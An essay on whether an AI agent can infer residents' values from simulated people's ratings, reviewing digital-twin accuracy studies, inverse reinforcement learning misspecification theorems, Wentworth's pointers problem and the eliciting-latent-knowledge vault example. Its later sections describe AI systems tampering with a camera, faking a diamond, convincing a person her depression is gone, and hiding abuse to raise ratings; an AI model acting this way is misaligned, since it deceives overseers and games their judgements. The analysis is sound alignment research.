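An agent in a real city would have to learn from whatever records were available. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) built digital twins of 500 people from the German Socio-Economic Panel, a household survey that was not designed for this purpose. The study gave three open-weight models up to 766 answers about each person and tested them on 183 other questions. The best accuracy was 78.8 per cent, with partial credit for near misses, and the best correlation across people was 0.59. One of the models scored about 65 per cent accuracy without any personal information.

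A correlation of 0.59 is three times what Peng and colleagues found, but the questions were again different. Most were about employment, income, housing, migration, family and other circumstances, and only 3.8 per cent were in the category for attitudes, values and personality. The researchers also picked the test questions at random from the same survey, so the models often had answers on closely related subjects. Knowing a person's job and household can make their income much easier to predict without helping to predict how they would rate a congestion charge.

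Kinzinger and Hartmann found that more data helped most on questions that required information about the individual. As they added answers, accuracy rose by 8.6 percentage points on the hardest third of the questions, compared with 2.2 points on the easiest third. The models also did better with the original questions and answers than with a written summary. In one summary, "does not apply at all" became "she does not", which lost how strongly she had answered. An agent that compresses its records of people could lose the same kind of information.

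People's own writing is a less reliable source. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (November 2026), Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues had models read people's Facebook posts and complete a 60-question personality test as those people. The posts did not consistently improve the predictions, and adding more posts did not steadily reduce the errors. The models did best for people who scored near the middle of each trait. For people with very high or low scores, the models often predicted scores near the middle, or did well at one extreme and badly at the other.

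The average error can hide this failure because most people are near the middle. If 90 residents rate a future 0.5 and ten rate it 0.1, predicting 0.5 for everyone gives an average error of only 0.04 but misses every resident who strongly dislikes it. The models in this test included GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, which are now old. Newer models might learn more from the same posts, but a low average error alone wouldn't show that they do.

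### Predicting groups

Predicting a group's answers is easier than predicting an individual's, and the newest models predict groups fairly well. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) compares a small model that can run on a laptop with Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 5.5, using the share of answers that would have to change for the predicted distribution to match the real one. On opinion surveys, this share was about 6 per cent for all three models. On a set of new questions, it was 4.7 per cent for the small model, 3.7 for Opus 5 and 3.3 for Opus 5.5.

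Here too, a general average provides much of the accuracy. On another set of questions, the small model's error was 4.5 per cent, while using the national figure for every group gave an error of 5.6 per cent. The models were less reliable about how groups differed. On predicting the direction of the difference, the small model scored 84 per cent and Opus 5.5 scored 81 per cent, with half credit for predicting no difference. If drivers and bus passengers disagree about a plan, a model could predict the city's overall opinion well and still be wrong about which group likes the plan more.

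### Which errors would matter to Hibbard's agent

Hibbard's agent doesn't necessarily need to know who holds which opinion, because swapping two residents' ratings of a future leaves its utility unchanged. Ahn and colleagues distinguish between predicting the average answer, the distribution of answers, and each individual's answer. The agent's final sum depends only on the distribution, so a correlation of 0.20 across people would do no harm if the agent predicted the right number of people for each rating.

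The predicted distribution of answers is usually too narrow. The twins' answers varied less than those of the people they simulated on 154 of Peng and colleagues' 164 outcomes. When Claude Opus 5.5 was given only demographics, the spread of its simulated GSS answers was 70 per cent of the real spread. Giving it interviews and surveys raised this to 87 per cent. Narrow answers are not inevitable, since Kinzinger and Hartmann found a nearly human spread for one of their models. But a model that understates real disagreement tends to rate divisive futures too highly.

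Making a model's predictions more varied can make their average less accurate. Ahn and colleagues examined a version of GPT-4.1 that Peng's team had trained further on participants' earlier answers. The training raised the spread of its predictions from 63 to 93 per cent of the human spread, but its typical error in predicting the average answer to a question rose from 8.6 to 20.3 points on a 100-point scale. The model also captured less of how people reacted to particular questions. For Hibbard's agent, a 20-point error in the average could easily outweigh the benefit of a realistic spread.

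Simulated opinions also follow political ideology too closely. In the GSS, the average strength of the correlation between people's attitudes and their political ideology was 0.26. In the simulations, it was 0.57 when the model was given only demographics and 0.38 when it was given interviews and surveys. A model with this fault might predict that a conservative shopkeeper opposes the congestion charge, even though she cycles to work and would welcome quieter streets. If the city has many people like her, the agent will misjudge support for the plan even if it counts the conservatives correctly.

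The simulations were also too consistent. Given the same interview and survey data twice, Claude Opus 5.5 repeated its GSS answer 95 per cent of the time, while people asked again two weeks later repeated theirs 80 per cent of the time. On individual personality questions, the figures were 91 and 58 per cent. People's moods and circumstances can change in two weeks, so some of the difference is expected. But Hibbard's formula averages over the answers a person might give. If a resident would rate a future 0.3 on half of days and 0.7 on the rest, her average is 0.5, and a simulation that always answers 0.7 is off by 0.2. The agent also can't tell from the simulation's repeated answers that hers is uncertain.

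Park and colleagues' simulations also usually predicted the direction of an effect in the five psychology experiments but exaggerated its size, which could distort comparisons between futures. The median exaggeration was by a factor of 4.9 when the simulations used interviews and surveys, and 8.2 when they used demographics alone. Roughly a third of the exaggeration in the first case came from the narrow spread of the simulated answers, because the researchers measured effects relative to that spread. The rest came from larger differences between the groups' predicted answers.

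The model's exaggeration of differences varied from about two times in one experiment to about seven times in another. Uneven exaggeration can change how the agent ranks plans by their average ratings, whereas equal exaggeration would not. Suppose a safe plan has an average rating of 0.60, and a riskier plan has an 80 per cent chance of 0.62 and a 20 per cent chance of 0.50. The riskier plan's expected rating is 0.596, so the safe plan is slightly better. If the model multiplies the gain over the safe plan by five and the loss by two, it predicts 0.70 and 0.40 for the two outcomes. The riskier plan's expected rating becomes 0.64, and the agent chooses it.

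### Familiar questions and new ones

Nearly all these tests ask about familiar subjects, such as people's personalities, finances and views on current issues. Language models may also have been trained on text about the surveys and experiments themselves. Peng and colleagues found a clear example with the default effect, people's tendency to keep a preselected option. The twins showed a strong default effect in a famous experiment but not in a new one. They may have reproduced the famous result because the published finding was in their training data, rather than because they could predict how people would react.

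Training on one set of studies also did little to help with others. Ahn and colleagues tested a model that other researchers had trained on 170 social science experiments. It explained 7.6 per cent of the variation around the average answers in those experiments, but only 0.7 per cent in 40 new experiments, where an untrained model explained 1.8 per cent. A world model could similarly become very good at predicting answers to a city's usual surveys without getting better at predicting reactions to a new kind of city.

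Some of Park and colleagues' experiments come closer to moral judgement. One tested whether describing people in dehumanising terms changes others' willingness to harm them. The real participants showed almost no effect. Simulations based on demographics showed a clear effect, and those based on surveys showed a smaller one in the opposite direction. Simulations based on interviews, with or without surveys, correctly showed no significant effect. This suggests that detailed information about people can help with moral questions, but it is only one experiment.

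Researchers already use simulated people to study questions about the future. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026) simulates how adults with different skills would evaluate Canada's national AI strategy. This task is much closer to Hibbard's proposal than predicting a GSS answer is, because it involves judging a plan whose effects people have not yet experienced. High accuracy on the GSS doesn't establish that these simulated evaluations are accurate. To test them, researchers would have to ask real adults with the same range of skills to judge the same strategy.

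## How far can a wrong account of behaviour distort inferred values?

Even if a world model passed every such test and always correctly predicted what residents would say and do, the agent would still have to infer what they value, because answers and choices are only evidence of values. To use that evidence, the agent needs a response model, which is an assumption about how people's answers and choices depend on what they value.

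Suppose the night nurse rates the congestion charge 0.3. If people say exactly how much they value a future, its value to her is 0.3. If people rate unfamiliar plans 0.2 too low, as Stockholm's residents may have done before their trial, its value to her is 0.5. If she gives the rating she thinks her colleagues would approve of, it reveals little about her values. Predicting the 0.3 perfectly doesn't show which of these assumptions is right. Hibbard's formula uses the rating unadjusted, which amounts to assuming that people say exactly how much they value a future.

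Most research on response models comes from inverse reinforcement learning and deals with choices. The simplest model assumes that people always choose the option that is best for them. A common alternative, Boltzmann rationality, assumes that they usually do, but make more mistakes when the options are close in value. The probability of choosing an option is proportional to e^(β × value), where a higher β means fewer mistakes. With β = 1, a resident who takes the bus on 73 per cent of days and drives on the rest values the bus about 1 unit more than driving, because ln(0.73 ÷ 0.27) is about 1.

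If her β is really 2, the difference is only 0.5, but the agent is still right that she prefers the bus. A mistake about her reasons can do more harm. If she takes the bus only because she wrongly believes that parking is very expensive, she may prefer driving, which is the opposite of what the agent inferred.

### Opposite values, identical behaviour

An agent might try to avoid this problem by inferring both the response model and the values from behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed why behaviour alone can't determine both. They describe a person by a reward function R, which represents her values, and a planner p, which includes all her biases and mistakes and turns R into her behaviour, p(R). They assume that the agent already knows what she would do in every possible situation, so further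 observation can't help.

At least three accounts fit a resident who takes the bus every morning:

| Value of the bus | Value of driving | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Takes the option she values most |
| −1 | 0 | Takes the option she values least |
| 0 | 0 | Takes the bus, whatever she values |

Armstrong and Mindermann show how to build all three accounts for any behaviour. Even the account in the top row is odd, because it gives a value of 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else. If she boards the wrong bus by mistake, it implies that she wanted to take that bus.

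Armstrong and Mindermann also prove that any reward function can fit any behaviour, because for any behaviour there is a planner that ignores the person's values and always produces that behaviour. An agent that ruled out no reward function could therefore make very bad choices. Using an earlier theorem, they show that whatever such an agent does, some possible reward function gives it at least half of the largest possible regret.

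The paper also has a more plausible example than the commuter who always picks the option she likes least. Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house, which only one possible hand could beat. Bob has been betting very confidently, as if he had that hand, but Alice stays in. She may want the money and expect to win, judging by the cards. Or she may want to charm Bob by letting him win and expect to lose, judging by his confidence. These goals are opposites in this game, and neither way of judging the odds is absurd.

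Normally we would watch Alice in other games and, if she folded a winning hand when she knew Bob's cards, conclude that she wanted him to win. But this assumes that she pursues her goals sensibly when she knows the cards, and her behaviour alone can't establish that. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that looking at how she reaches her decisions could help. They write two short programs for Alice. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and stays in if that chance is above a half, while the other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and stays in if it is below a half. An observer can learn from this only if they know what the parts of the program, or of Alice's brain, represent. Hibbard's agent has no such evidence, because it uses only what simulated people say and do.

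This problem is harder to resolve than the earlier choice between the commute program and the noise program, which a question about the ring road would have settled. Here, all the accounts predict the same answer to every question, because answering a question is behaviour too. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* contrasts this with physics, where two theories that always make the same predictions are equally useful for prediction. For an agent that acts on people's values, the choice of account matters, because one account of the commuter implies that more buses would be better and another implies that fewer would be.

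### Why a preference for simplicity doesn't help

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the strange accounts are among the simplest. If they are right, Hibbard's learning agent, which chooses between programs partly by their length, could not reject those accounts as too complicated.

They measure the simplicity of an account by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Any account of the resident also yields her behaviour, because the agent can apply the planner to the values. An account therefore can't be much shorter than the shortest description of her behaviour. A few extra instructions turn that description into any of the three accounts in the table, so all three are close to the minimum length.

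A sensible account of her behaviour also has an opposite, which reverses all her values and has the planner reverse them again before using them. This opposite account predicts the same behaviour and is longer by little more than two minus signs.

Even a small difference in length matters under Hibbard's prior. If the reversal added ten bits, the opposite account would have about a thousandth of the sensible account's prior weight. But the prior also favours the accounts in the table if they are shorter than the sensible one. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that they are, but only as a conjecture, because nobody has precisely defined "sensible".

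A sensible account of behaviour has to include the strength of each bias, which takes a lot of information. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a bias. In another study, American and Indian participants explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In research on the Allais paradox, a puzzle about gambles, participants disagreed about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

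Someone could in principle design a programming language in which the sensible account is a single symbol, but only if they already knew the sensible account. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't solve the problem either.

People nevertheless judge each other's motives all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions, which are beliefs about what people are likely to value and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Their argument holds even if prediction is perfect, so it isn't weakened by AI systems having become much better at predicting people since 2017. Hibbard's design also relies on a normative assumption, that people's ratings express their values. The theorem shows that a record of behaviour can't establish this assumption, though it may still be true.

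### When a nearly correct response model is enough

Every response model will be wrong to some extent, so designers need to know whether small errors in it cause only small errors in the inferred values. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proved one discouraging result about this and one encouraging one.

In their setting, the agent chooses the reward function that makes the person's recorded actions most probable under its response model. They measure the response model's error by its KL divergence from the person's real behaviour, a standard measure of how badly one set of probabilities predicts events that follow another. It is 0 when the two match. If the resident takes the bus on 73 per cent of days and the model predicts 70 per cent, the divergence is about 0.002.

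Theorem 2, the discouraging result, is about actions on a continuous scale. Suppose a resident sets a slider between 0 and 1 to divide a budget between roads and buses, and people who care about buses usually choose numbers near 1. This resident cares about roads. She behaves almost exactly as the response model predicts, except that she chooses numbers in one tiny interval near 1 more often than predicted. The interval is so narrow that she still rarely chooses a number in it. But if her only recorded choice is in that interval, the agent will conclude that she cares about buses.

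Hong and colleagues prove that such a person exists for any set of recorded choices and any response model, however small the permitted divergence. They state that the squared error in the inferred reward exceeds half of the largest possible squared error. That bound is too high when the agent infers a value in the middle of the range, because the error is then at most half the range, and its square is at most a quarter of the largest possible squared error. The argument still works if a quarter replaces the half.

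They consider this case unlikely in practice, because the person's odd attractions would have to coincide with exactly the choices the agent recorded. The theorem requires each recorded choice to be the most probable one, but on a continuous scale this is weaker than it sounds, because a single point can have the highest probability density even if the person hardly ever chooses a number near it.

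The encouraging result, Theorem 3, rules out such people by assuming strong log-concavity. Take any action, and plot the logarithm of its probability against the unknown reward. The assumption is that the curve always bends downwards, by at least some amount c. Each action then has a single best explanation, and becomes steadily less probable as the reward moves away from it. Under this assumption,

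expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2 ÷ c) × average divergence

The average covers the situations the person actually encounters. The limit applies to the squared error, so dividing the divergence by 100 divides the limit on the typical error by only 10.

This guarantee is weak when c is small. Suppose the unknown number is how much more the resident values the bus than driving, on a scale from −5 to 5, and she follows the Boltzmann model with β = 1. At the ends of the scale she makes the same choice more than 99 per cent of the time, so her choices reveal little about how strong her preference is. This makes c only about 0.0066, and 2 ÷ c about 300. With a divergence of 0.002, the guarantee allows a typical error of about 0.8.

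Log-concavity can also fail in simple situations. Hong and colleagues give an example on a grid of nine squares, where going up is the best move if the unknown reward is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. Someone who goes up could therefore have a low reward or a high one, but not one in the middle.

### False beliefs and short-sightedness

Hong and colleagues also calculate how much divergence two familiar human errors can cause. The response model assumes nearly optimal behaviour in each case. If the person has false beliefs about what actions lead to, the divergence is at most

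2 × A × R × Δ ÷ (1 − γ)²

Here A is the number of possible actions and R is the largest reward at one step. For each action, add up the differences between the probabilities that the person believes in and those that the model assumes. Δ is the largest of these totals. If the person is short-sighted, with a discount factor of γ′ instead of the assumed γ, the divergence is at most

2 × A × R × |γ − γ′| ÷ ((1 − γ)(1 − γ′))

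Both limits are proportional to the size of the error, but they can be very large. With two actions, a largest reward of 1, γ = 0.99 and Δ = 0.001, the limit for false beliefs is 40. With γ = 0.99 and γ′ = 0.98, the limit for short-sightedness is 200. Limits so far above the commuter's 0.002 guarantee almost nothing. The experiments are useful because the real divergence may be far smaller.

In the first experiments, a simulated person crossed a grid to reach a goal. The goal was worth 3, which the learner had to infer. The person could instead stop at a nearer square worth 1, and could get stuck in lava on the way. Each move had a 30 per cent chance of going in the wrong direction.

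An overconfident person underestimated that chance and headed for the goal too often, while a short-sighted one tended to settle for the nearer square. The learner assumed nearly optimal behaviour in both cases. On all three maps, small divergences led to small errors in the inferred reward.

Hong and colleagues then used Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The learner had to infer the pad's position from how the player flew. The results were similar for simulated players who misjudged the engines' power and for those still learning the game.

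Hong and colleagues also collected flights from ten people and trained a program to imitate them. The people tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. A learner that assumed skilled flying could easily mistake where they were trying to land. When the researchers changed the response model in steps from skilled flying towards the imitated human flying, the error in the inferred landing position fell. They saw no sign that a small remaining mismatch caused a large error.

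This is encouraging, but the tests were simple, with only one unknown number in each, and the ten people's flights were combined into a single imitation. The tests also improved the response model unusually directly, by blending it towards the correct answer. Real improvements usually correct one bias at a time, which can make the inferred values less accurate if two biases had been cancelling out. If residents overrate new roads because they like novelty and underrate them because they fear construction noise, correcting only for the fear would raise an estimate that was already about right.

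### How a tiny error can reverse the inferred values

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate studied the same problem without restricting the reward to a few unknown numbers. They asked which errors in a response model still allow an agent to infer the right values. One standard for "right" is that the inferred reward function picks out the same best policies as the true one, where a policy is a rule for what to do in every situation. A stricter standard is that it ranks all policies in the same order.

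If the response model assumes that people always choose the best option, any error in it can distort the inferred values. The Boltzmann model still identifies the best policies correctly if the person takes every option sometimes and the best ones most often. It is guaranteed to rank all policies correctly only if its sole error is in β. None of the standard models is guaranteed to identify even the best policies if it has the wrong discount factor or the wrong probabilities for the outcomes of actions.

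Skalse and Abate expected in 2023 that nearly correct figures would give nearly correct rankings. They tested this in their next paper and found that it isn't always true. The test required a measure of how far apart two reward functions are.

The ordinary numerical distance between two reward functions can be misleading. If one gives the congestion charge 0.001 and the ring road −0.001, and another gives the reverse, the two are less than 0.003 apart but rank the two plans in opposite order. Multiplying every reward by 1,000 gives a reward function that is far from the original but leads to the same choices. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, therefore use the STARC distance. It removes differences that can't affect the ranking of policies, scales what is left to the same size and then measures the gap. The distance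 is 0 if two reward functions rank all policies identically, 1 if the rankings are opposite, and about 0.5 if they are unrelated. A small STARC distance guarantees that the worst-case regret is small as a share of what is at stake, and a large distance guarantees that it isn't.

By this measure, any mistake in the discount factor, however small, can lead to an error of about 0.5 or more. Suppose a resident's discount factor is 0.95, and a plan would bring her a gain of 950 this year and a loss of 1,000 next year. For her these cancel exactly, because 0.95 × 1,000 is 950, so she behaves just like someone who cares about neither. But if the agent uses a discount factor of 0.96, it calculates that they add up to −10. If the plan instead brought a loss of 950 this year and a gain of 1,000 next year, the agent would get +10. When everything else about the plan is worth only 1 or 2, this mistake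 can decide whether the agent thinks she would want it.

A small error about probabilities can have the same effect. Suppose a resident takes a bus that she knows is on time half the time. Her choice fits at least two sets of values. The journey may be worth 1 to her whether or not the bus is late, or it may be worth 101 when the bus is on time and −99 when it is late, which also averages 1. If the agent believes that the bus is on time 49 per cent of the time, the journey is still worth 1 under the first set of values but averages −1 under the second.

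Skalse and Abate also prove, more generally, that under any continuous response model there are always people with opposite values who behave almost identically. A model is continuous if tiny changes in the rewards cause only tiny changes in behaviour, as in the Boltzmann model. With β = 1 in that model, a resident who prefers the bus by 0.01 takes it on 50.25 per cent of days, and one who prefers driving by 0.01 takes it on 49.75 per cent. An error of half a percentage point in the recorded frequency could make one look like the other.

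That example involves people who hardly care either way. Skalse and Abate (2024) concede in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that their proof shows a problem only for reward functions very close to zero, which may be unlikely. Requiring larger rewards doesn't remove the problem, because a bonus of 10 for every outcome makes a reward function large even if the part that affects choices is tiny.

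### Why the papers reach different conclusions

The theorems don't contradict each other, because they measure different things. Hong and colleagues average the squared difference between the true and inferred numbers over the data a person would typically produce. Skalse and Abate measure the difference in ranking, and a single bad case is enough for a response model to fail their test.

Skalse and Abate are right that the numerical distance can miss a reversed ranking. But the STARC distance treats a reversal as equally serious whether the person cares a little or a lot. That suits inverse reinforcement learning, where behaviour often doesn't reveal how strongly someone cares. Hibbard's agent works with ratings on a fixed scale from 0 to 1, so the numerical distance is often more relevant to it. If a resident's true ratings of two plans are 0.501 and 0.499, reversing them would leave her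 with a plan she rates only 0.002 lower.

The number of unknowns matters at least as much. In Hong and colleagues' grid, the learner knew everything about the rewards except the value of the goal, so it could not infer a large benefit and a large cost that cancelled. Skalse and Abate allow any reward function, including those with such cancelling values. They note in the 2023 paper that a wrong discount factor need not cause an error if only one kind of step can earn any reward. A city's residents have far more than one unknown value, so the small experiments probably understate the error.

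The papers also differ in which cases they treat as natural. Hong and colleagues dismiss the person with the odd attraction on the slider as artificial, which seems fair. A wrong discount factor is much harder to dismiss, because published estimates of how people discount the future vary widely. The pair of huge values that makes a small mistake disastrous may be unnatural, but people do face large considerations that nearly balance, such as a well-paid job with a long commute and a worse-paid job near home. An agent that slightly misjudges how a person facing that choice weighs the future could easily misread what she wants.

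Skalse and Abate also object that Hong and colleagues leave log-concavity mostly unexamined and assume that exactly one reward function fits the data best. With real data, many reward functions usually fit equally well. Hong and colleagues acknowledge both limitations and warn that relying on their bound when log-concavity fails could lead to catastrophically bad inferences without anyone noticing.

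We can't tell from a worst-case result how often the worst case occurs. Skalse and Abate describe a way to move towards an answer. Suppose 95 per cent of people have values in some restricted set, the agent considers only values in that set, and the response model is reliable within it. The agent will then be nearly right about the values of at least 95 per cent of people. To use this approach, someone would have to specify the set, which again requires normative assumptions about what people are likely to value.

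### The wrong bias, or the wrong options

*Human irrationality* (2021), by Chan, Critch and Dragan, tested a range of biases from psychology. Skalse and Abate report that, in this study, assuming the wrong response model could cause large errors in the inferred reward, and bringing the model closer to the actual behaviour reduced them. According to Hong and colleagues, the study also found that an agent could learn more from an irrational person than from a perfectly rational one if it knew the type of irrationality.

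A resident who always takes the better option reveals only which one is better. If she makes mistakes more often when the options are close, the frequency of her mistakes also shows how much better it is. But the agent has to know what kind of mistakes she makes. Hong and colleagues also mention that Shah and colleagues (2019) tried to learn people's biases from their behaviour across similar tasks, which proved difficult without prior knowledge of the biases.

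An agent can also be wrong about which options a person had. For example, it might conclude that someone loves driving when she drives only because there is no bus. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020) studied this kind of error, and Skalse and Abate report that it can be catastrophic. Ratings only partly avoid the problem. A resident might rate the ring road 0.7 if she thinks the alternative is to do nothing, but only 0.4 if she knows the city could afford a tram. An agent that treats the 0.7 as a judgement of the road alone misses that she was comparing it with doing nothing.

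### Taking a rating at face value

Hibbard's simple response model has an advantage over those used in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers values from choices. That inference can magnify small errors, because people with very different values may behave in almost the same way. Hibbard's model takes ratings at face value, so it doesn't magnify errors, except that the function f can enlarge errors in low ratings.

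Correcting for a known bias can lose this advantage. Suppose residents avoid extreme answers, so that their ratings are only a fifth as far from 0.5 as their values are. A rating of 0.56 then means a value of 0.8. To recover the value, the agent has to multiply the rating's distance from 0.5 by five, which also multiplies any error in the predicted rating by five. A prediction that is wrong by 0.02 gives a value that is wrong by 0.1. If the ratings are actually a quarter as far from 0.5 as the values, a rating of 0.56 means a value of 0.74, and the agent's estimate of 0.8 is wrong by 0.06 even if it predicted the rating perfectly.

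Without the correction, the agent would have used 0.56 in that case and been wrong by 0.18, so an imperfect correction can still help. But it helps only if the designers are right about the direction of the bias and roughly right about its size, and they can't learn either from the predicted ratings alone.

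## Would a perfectly predicted answer reveal what people value?

Suppose the world model makes no mistakes about the city or its residents, and the residents answer honestly. Each predicted rating is then exactly what the real resident would have said after exploring the same scene. The rating can still be a poor guide to her values, because she bases it on what she saw, and she also cares about things she didn't see.

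Better prediction also wouldn't solve two problems that Hibbard concedes. Simulated people visualise a future instead of living in it, and human values don't satisfy the conditions for a utility function.

### Visualising a future and living in it

In the agent's model, a bus passenger can briefly explore a future street. She can ride the new route and see how crowded it is, but she can't find out how she would feel about the ride after two hundred winter mornings. Hibbard suggests in his book that the simulation could include senses besides sight, and he expects it to reveal a lot about a person's health, freedom and happiness. He accepts that it would still be less accurate than real experience.

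A resident of the future city would have experience of living there, but Hibbard rules her out as a respondent because the agent might have altered her. A longer visit would give the present resident more experience, but it could change her too. After a simulated year in the city, she would have picked up some of its residents' habits and loyalties, and the designers would have to decide whether her rating still counted as the view of someone from today.

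The designers could measure well-being objectively instead of asking people. Hibbard objects that somebody would have to write the rules for the measure and perhaps judge individual cases, which leaves room for ambiguity and corruption.

### Putting values on a single scale

A utility function can represent a person's preferences only if she can compare any two futures and her preferences are consistent. If she prefers a tram to a ring road and the ring road to a congestion charge, she must also prefer the tram to the charge. Real preferences can be circular. A resident might choose the tram over the road because it is quieter, the road over the charge because it costs her less, and the charge over the tram because it avoids years of building work. Hibbard acknowledges that people may combine several factors with no strong reason for choosing among them.

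If the agent asks her to rate each plan separately, her three ratings can't form a cycle. Suppose she rates the tram 0.7, the road 0.6 and the charge 0.5. The agent will then pick the tram over the charge, although she would have picked the charge. The agent's choices are consistent because of the rating scale, not because her preferences are.

Multiplying ratings by probabilities also assumes that her ratings reflect her attitude to risk. Suppose she rates the best possible future 1, the worst 0 and a modest tram line 0.5. Leaving aside the function f, the agent will prefer a plan with a 70 per cent chance of the best future and a 30 per cent chance of the worst to the tram, because the plan's expected rating is 0.7. But she might want at least an 80 per cent chance of the best future before she would give up the tram and risk the worst. In the standard theory the tram then has a utility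 of 0.8, and an agent that respected her attitude to risk would build it. Hibbard's respondents rate one future at a time, so their ratings don't show which risks they would accept. The designers could fix this by asking about gambles as well.

### Caring about things we can't see

John Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* (2020) describes a gap between answers and values that a better question wouldn't close so easily. Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, imagines an AI that shows him pictures of possible worlds and asks him to rank them. In one world, a genocide is taking place in a country that gets little attention, and in another there is no genocide. Unless the AI already treats this difference as important enough to show him, the pictures look much the same and he ranks the two worlds about equally, although he would much prefer the second. If a few pictures include mass graves, probably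 from news broadcasts, he ranks those low, and the AI may wrongly infer that he wants genocides to stay out of the news.

Hibbard's respondents can look around for themselves, but this helps only if they know where to look. Suppose the contractor building the ring road has taken its workers' passports and locks them in at night on a site across the city. The night nurse explores her own street and sees a finished road. She would rate this future 0.7 if she knew the workers were free and 0.1 if she knew they weren't. From what she knows about builders, she puts the chance of such abuse at 2 per cent, so her best estimate is

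0.98 × 0.7 + 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.688

She gives this rating to both the future with the abuse and the one without it, and a perfect world model predicts both answers correctly. But by her own values, the future without the abuse is worth 0.7 and the one with it is worth 0.1. The agent simulated both futures, so its model contains the fact that would have changed her answer.

In the formal version, Wentworth treats the person as an ideal reasoner, so that irrationality can't be to blame. Her world model is a diagram of variables, X, with arrows to show which ones influence which. She chooses the action a that maximises

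E[u(X) | do(a)]

This is the average of her utility u over everything that might be true if she takes that action. Her senses supply only raw data such as light and sound. Nearly everything else in X, including trees, cars and other people's happiness, is a latent variable that she has to infer. Her utility depends mostly on these latent variables, and on their true values rather than her estimates. She wants the workers to be free, and merely believing they are free would not satisfy her. But she can only calculate the average, so her choices and ratings can reflect only that.

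She doesn't have to calculate all of it, either. To choose between two actions, she only needs to know how her utility would differ between them, so she can ignore every variable that both actions leave unchanged. She can therefore care about a stranger she will never meet or even think about. If nothing she does affects the stranger, her choices contain no evidence of how much she cares. Hibbard asks people to rate a whole future, which is harder. An ideal reasoner would never need that rating to act, and a real person may be unable to work it out.

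The ratings also can't show whether people care about the workers or about appearances. A neighbour might not mind what happens to the workers but dislike signs of abuse, and might lower their rating by exactly as much as the nurse whenever such signs appear. The two would then give identical ratings after every possible visit to the future street. Hiding the building site better would satisfy the neighbour but not the nurse, yet an agent that maximised their ratings would treat it as an improvement for both.

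### When the AI's model has no such thing

The agent could instead look in its own, more accurate model for whatever the nurse cares about and check it there. In Hibbard's earlier design, which works roughly like this, the designers describe what matters and the agent finds something that fits. This approach requires something in the agent's model to correspond to each latent variable in the nurse's model. To her, those variables feel like pointers to real things. Wentworth's pointers problem is to work out what, if anything, they correspond to in the world or in another model.

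His example of a failure is a person who values the happiness of ghosts. She wants the ghosts to be happy, not just to believe that they are, but an accurate model contains no ghosts. If this were a minor wish, she could drop it. Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, makes the case harder by imagining someone whose whole morality, including her reasons for being honest and working hard, is based on pleasing her ancestors' ghosts. If she learned that there are no ghosts, she wouldn't know what to do or trust her first reaction.

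Demski also uses depression as a more ordinary example. Many psychologists believe that depression is a set of problems that reinforce each other, rather than a single hidden condition. An AI might model each problem and link in detail without having any variable for depression. If someone asked it to reduce depression, it could fall back on her cruder model and do the job badly. Worse, it could try to convince her that depression had gone. Demski suggests that the AI's estimates should track what she cares about, by her own standards for tracking it well. She might then trust the AI's judgement over her own, as a patient might trust an outstanding psychiatrist's.

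Hibbard's design seems to avoid the mismatch. If a resident cares about the character of her neighbourhood, the agent needs no variable for it, because it shows her the street and lets her judge. But she can judge only from what she sees, as the nurse did. Wentworth describes a general dilemma in which an AI that uses the person's model may be wrong about the world, while an AI that uses its own may have no definition of what she values. Hibbard's agent uses its own model to work out the future and the simulated person to judge it, but it gives that person little except sights and sounds.

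### Telling the respondent what the AI knows

The agent could tell the nurse about the workers before she answers, but it first needs a way to get facts out of its model that no camera would show. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) study this problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, using an imaginary vault that protects a diamond.

An AI operates the vault's machinery and has a predictor that works out what a camera will show after any sequence of actions. People judge the predicted videos, and the AI looks for actions whose videos they would like. Some sequences are too complicated for people to follow, and might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. To predict correctly that the camera will still show a diamond after a theft, the predictor has to represent the tampering somehow, so it has information that the video doesn't show.

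The researchers then add a reporter, which reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People train it on cases simple enough for them to be sure of the answer, and hope it will answer just as truthfully in complicated ones. This training could produce a "direct translator", which puts the predictor's information about the diamond into human terms, or a "human simulator", which works out what a person would conclude from the video and the actions alone.

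| Case | Is the diamond there? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, no theft | Yes | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| Simple, obvious theft | No | "No" | "No" |
| Complicated, hidden theft | No | "No" | "Yes" |

The training data contains only simple cases, because people can't reliably label the hidden theft. Both reporters answer them all correctly, so they get the same score in training. If people mislabel a case, the human simulator scores better, because it repeats their mistake.

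The translator's job may be easy to describe in a particular case. Suppose the predictor records what is at each position in space, while a person thinks of the diamond as being in the vault, in a robber's bag or out of the country. The translator can then search the positions for the diamond and determine which description applies. Christiano and colleagues have no precise way to specify such a translation in general.

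Hibbard's simulated respondent is a human simulator, because the agent shows her the evidence and returns whatever she would conclude from it. Predicting her more accurately makes her a more exact human simulator but doesn't make her a translator.

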